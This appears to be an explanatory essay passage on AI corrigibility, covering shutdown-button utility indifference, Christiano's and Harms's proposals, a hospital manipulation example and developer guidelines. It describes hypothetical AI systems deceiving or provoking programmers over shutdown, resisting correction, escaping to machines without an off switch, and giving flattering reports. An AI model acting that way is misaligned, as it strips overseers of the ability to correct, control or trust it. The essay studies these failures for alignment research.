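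Larger projects can be divided into limited tasks. A reader of *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), which introduces a proposal about corrigibility, noted that the researcher Eric Drexler favours AI systems with very bounded goals, and that such systems seem to become corrigible as a side effect. The reader saw hints of this approach in software development, where teams of Claude models each do fairly simple tasks instead of one model doing everything.

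However, small tasks can add up to something nobody intended. One AI might design a molecule, another order the ingredients and a third book a laboratory, each staying within its limits and none checking whether the molecule is a poison. Whoever checks the whole project needs a broader idea of what people would object to than any of the AIs working on it. Developers are also tempted to remove the limits, because a customer may pay more for an AI that runs the entire project.

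Building a limited AI also doesn't prevent somebody else from building an unlimited one. Some researchers hope to use limited systems to learn how to make more ambitious systems safe before anyone builds them. Others would have a general AI describe plans but never carry them out. People could then reject a plan they disliked, but they might approve a harmful one because they didn't understand what it would do.

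### An AI that accepts correction

Mistakes in an AI's goal are less dangerous if people can correct them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, explain why an AI might resist. An AI that maximises some utility function will usually achieve more of it by continuing to maximise it. It therefore has a reason to stop its programmers from changing its goal, even if it knows that they meant to give it a different one. A corrigible AI would do at least the following:

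- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or switch it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Uncertainty about the goal does not guarantee any of this. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect it to learn from their complaints. The AI may study whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The programmers' mistake was the instruction to maximise satisfaction, and the AI is uncertain only about what satisfies people.

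Penalties for deception don't work well either, because the AI still has a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when a sensible engineer would redesign the heating element.

They then analyse a simple AI with a shutdown button. The AI acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. If they don't press it, the AI's utility is *U*<sub>N</sub>, the programmers' first attempt at a goal. If they do, its utility is *U*<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down.

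In an invented example, normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The AI can deceive them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either takes effort that reduces the value of normal operation to 9. The table shows the AI's expected utility.

| Value of shutting down | AI does neither | AI deceives the programmers | AI provokes the programmers |
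|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If the AI values shutting down too little, it does best by deceiving the programmers. If it values shutting down too much, it does best by alarming them, perhaps by deliberately doing harm. It has no reason to do either when it values shutting down and carrying on equally.

This balance is hard to keep, because an AI that wins a lottery, for example, suddenly has more to lose from a shutdown. *Utility indifference*, a technique devised by Armstrong, restores the balance by adding a correction to *U*<sub>S</sub>. For each first action *a*, the correction is

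*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | button not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | button pressed, *a*],

where E stands for the average the AI expects. Being shut down is then always worth exactly as much to the AI as carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove that an AI with this correction will shut down when someone presses the button, and will not pay any cost merely to change the chance of a press. They also prove that it chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, and this causes new trouble.

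Suppose an AI is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and it plans as if no one will ever press its shutdown button. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so. Pressing the button would then stop the AI but not the machines.

The AI may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value without a press is now 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, although the arm does not affect the coin. An AI that could not reach its own button might instead commit to destructive behaviour after bad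 luck, so that the programmers would press the button.

Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They are less hopeful about fixing the problem with the machinery, because it seems central to how the correction works. Their results apply to AI systems that maximise a utility function, and Soares and colleagues raise the possibility of abandoning that framework.

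### Whether approximate corrigibility corrects itself

Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, proposes an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about how it should behave. If she presses the off switch, it turns off because that is what she wants, so the design does not need to balance rewards.

Christiano thinks an AI needs only a rough model of a person to predict that she wants the off switch to work and doesn't want anyone to lie to her. He also expects this prediction to become easier as AI improves. Working out how to deceive someone takes much more intelligence than recognising that a plan would deceive her, so an AI capable of the deception should be able to predict that she would object.

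Christiano also argues that an AI that starts out approximately corrigible will tend to become more so. Even if it has only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, it can tell that she wants that idea to be more accurate, so it will help her correct it. It will also try to build successors that serve her actual preferences instead of its own distorted version of them. He compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam as most accounts of the problem suggest.

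Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of AI adds 1 unit of error to its understanding of what the overseer wants. Without correction, the error reaches 20 after 20 generations. If the overseer and the AI halve the existing error before building each successor, the error stays below 2. But if an error of 1.5 is enough to make the AI hide its mistakes, the corrections stop after the second generation.

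The argument therefore depends on how much error corrigibility can survive. Christiano thinks it can survive very little if the AI pursues what it believes to be the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because this serves them. A slight disagreement about those values would then make the AI and the overseer adversaries. An AI that cares directly about the overseer's present wishes should tolerate more error. This reverses premise 2 (that what people value is too complex and too easily spoiled to write down) for one important case, since a small mistake about the overseer's values would no longer ruin everything.

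An AI that can predict an objection may not respect it, and training may fail to make it do so reliably. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* warns that AI systems trained to be corrigible are likely to learn "brittle proxies" that work in training but differ slightly from what was intended. For example, an AI might learn to leave its off switch alone in every test without learning to leave its overseer in control, and then copy itself to a computer that has no off switch. Christiano acknowledges that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to such failures and does not itself protect against them.

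In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky (2016) agreed that it is an empirical question how hard these problems will be if researchers treat them as things for an AI to learn. He was more worried about whether anyone could settle the question in time. Optimists can say that better prediction will fix any bad behavior in weak systems, and pessimists can say that more powerful systems will behave differently even if weak ones behave well.

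### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. If an AI values both curing diseases and being corrigible, it has a reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown would prevent some cures. Harms's AI would cure diseases only because its *principal* (the person or group it serves) wanted it to, so it would lose nothing it cared about if the principal changed their mind.

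In *0. CAST*, Harms describes corrigibility as a fairly simple property that underlies obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down. If he is right, the AI's goal could be described briefly even though human values cannot. He disagrees with Christiano's claim that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences will automatically make it corrigible. For example, an overseer might prefer cheerful progress reports to accurate ones, and an AI that satisfied this preference would make itself harder to correct.

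Harms also proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility, but later wrote that it had "failed catastrophically", because it would give an AI an incentive to ruin the universe. He also became less confident that a nearly corrigible AI would become more corrigible, since a small change to a mind can greatly change how corrigible it is. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially nobody had tested his approach in practice. The approach may still be sound, but the evidence for it consists of arguments.

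A perfectly corrigible AI could also cause a disaster if the wrong people controlled it. Harms says people must ensure that such an AI answers only to wise representatives. Human values then affect the outcome through the choice of principal instead of the AI's goal. Choosing a principal raises much the same questions as deciding whose values CEV should include.

A commenter on Christiano's post raised a related difficulty. If two countries ask an AI to enforce a treaty, neither can trust it if the other can override it. Christiano suggested that the AI could answer to a court, although people would still have to set up a court that both countries trusted.

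### Curing a disease without manipulating anyone

The main objection to all these designs is that their instructions depend on human values. Every action has countless side effects, and an AI that tries to avoid bad ones has to know that people care more about a dead dog than a few displaced air molecules. Even "shut down" is hard to define. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that is told to shut down when it is halfway through constructing a building. Abandoning its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking the structure apart first requires some of the AI to keep running for hours or days.

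"Manipulate" is harder still, because everything an AI tells its operators will influence them. A commenter on Christiano's post proposed judging an influence by what the person would have wanted if she had known about it. This test would allow an AI to help a man keep to a diet if he has asked for that kind of help. But finding out what someone would want if she knew more is extrapolation, which is what makes CEV difficult.

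Suppose a hospital asks an AI to find a cure for a fatal lung disease without manipulating the director who supervises the work. The AI needs to know at least the following about people:

- **What the director means by a cure.** Killing every patient would eliminate the disease, and so might keeping them all in a coma.
- **Which harms patients would accept.** Most would put up with a week of nausea to survive, but many might refuse a drug that erased their memories.
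- **What counts as consent.** Volunteers have to understand the risks of a trial, and a signature alone does not show that they do.
- **What the director needs to hear.** The AI cannot tell her everything it knows about a drug, and it could mislead her by leaving out the wrong fact.
- **How wording affects her judgement.** "90% survive" and "10% die" describe the same result, but she may react to them differently.
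- **How to stop.** If she ends the project, some volunteers may still depend on the treatment.

This is a lot to know, but most of it is ordinary knowledge about medicine and conversation, much of which language models have already learned. The AI does not need to know what the director would think of merging memories, or what she would conclude after centuries of reflection. The list also differs from the moral part of human values that some people would give an AI, because much of the list is about communicating clearly.

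The difficult case is an AI that can predict the director's decisions very well. Suppose it knows that she will approve a drug if it shows her one accurate graph and reject the drug if it shows her another. Its choice of graph then decides the outcome, even though it says nothing false. To choose fairly, it has to know which graph would give her the understanding she would want on reflection, and that takes a much better model of her.

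The hospital can reduce this need by giving the AI fewer choices. It could require a fixed report with the same twelve figures for every drug, or have a separate AI make the case against approval. The first AI would still decide which drugs to report, and the director might miss something important that the figures left out. But she would not have to rely on the first AI's judgement about how to influence her.

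So the AI still needs a model of human values, but a smaller one. The AI has to be right about the few things that keep people informed and in control, and it can be roughly right about the rest as long as they can correct it. Nothing on the hospital's list requires a copy of the director's mind. An AI with no model of human values seems practical only for tasks as narrow as designing a bracket, where people set every limit themselves.

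### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and is used in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values, but also not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. If these conflict, oversight generally comes first, because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. Claude may refuse to help with something it considers wrong and explain why, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down.

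Harms recommends pure corrigibility, but Anthropic also wants protection against people who would misuse an obedient AI, including people within the company. Good values are supposed to limit the harm if the people in charge are bad, and deference is supposed to limit the harm if the AI's values are bad. But the same training produces both safeguards, so a single flaw could damage both. The values could also weaken the deference. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls corrigibility unnatural because a rational agent should want to keep the preferences it has.

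OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, put more weight on instructions. In the 2025 versions, a chain of command puts OpenAI's rules first, then those of the businesses that use its models, then the requests of individual users. Under the guidelines, a model doing a longer task should act within an agreed scope and control its side effects. This resembles the proposal for limited tasks, and it relies on the model to recognise and stay within what its operators have authorised.

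Suppose a developer finds in internal tests that a new AI does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The AI may have misunderstood what its operators meant, or it may have understood them and carried on anyway. A better model of people, even an upload, would help with the misunderstanding but would not make the AI respect a limit it already understood. The developer could hold back the release without knowing the cause, as long as humans still controlled that decision.
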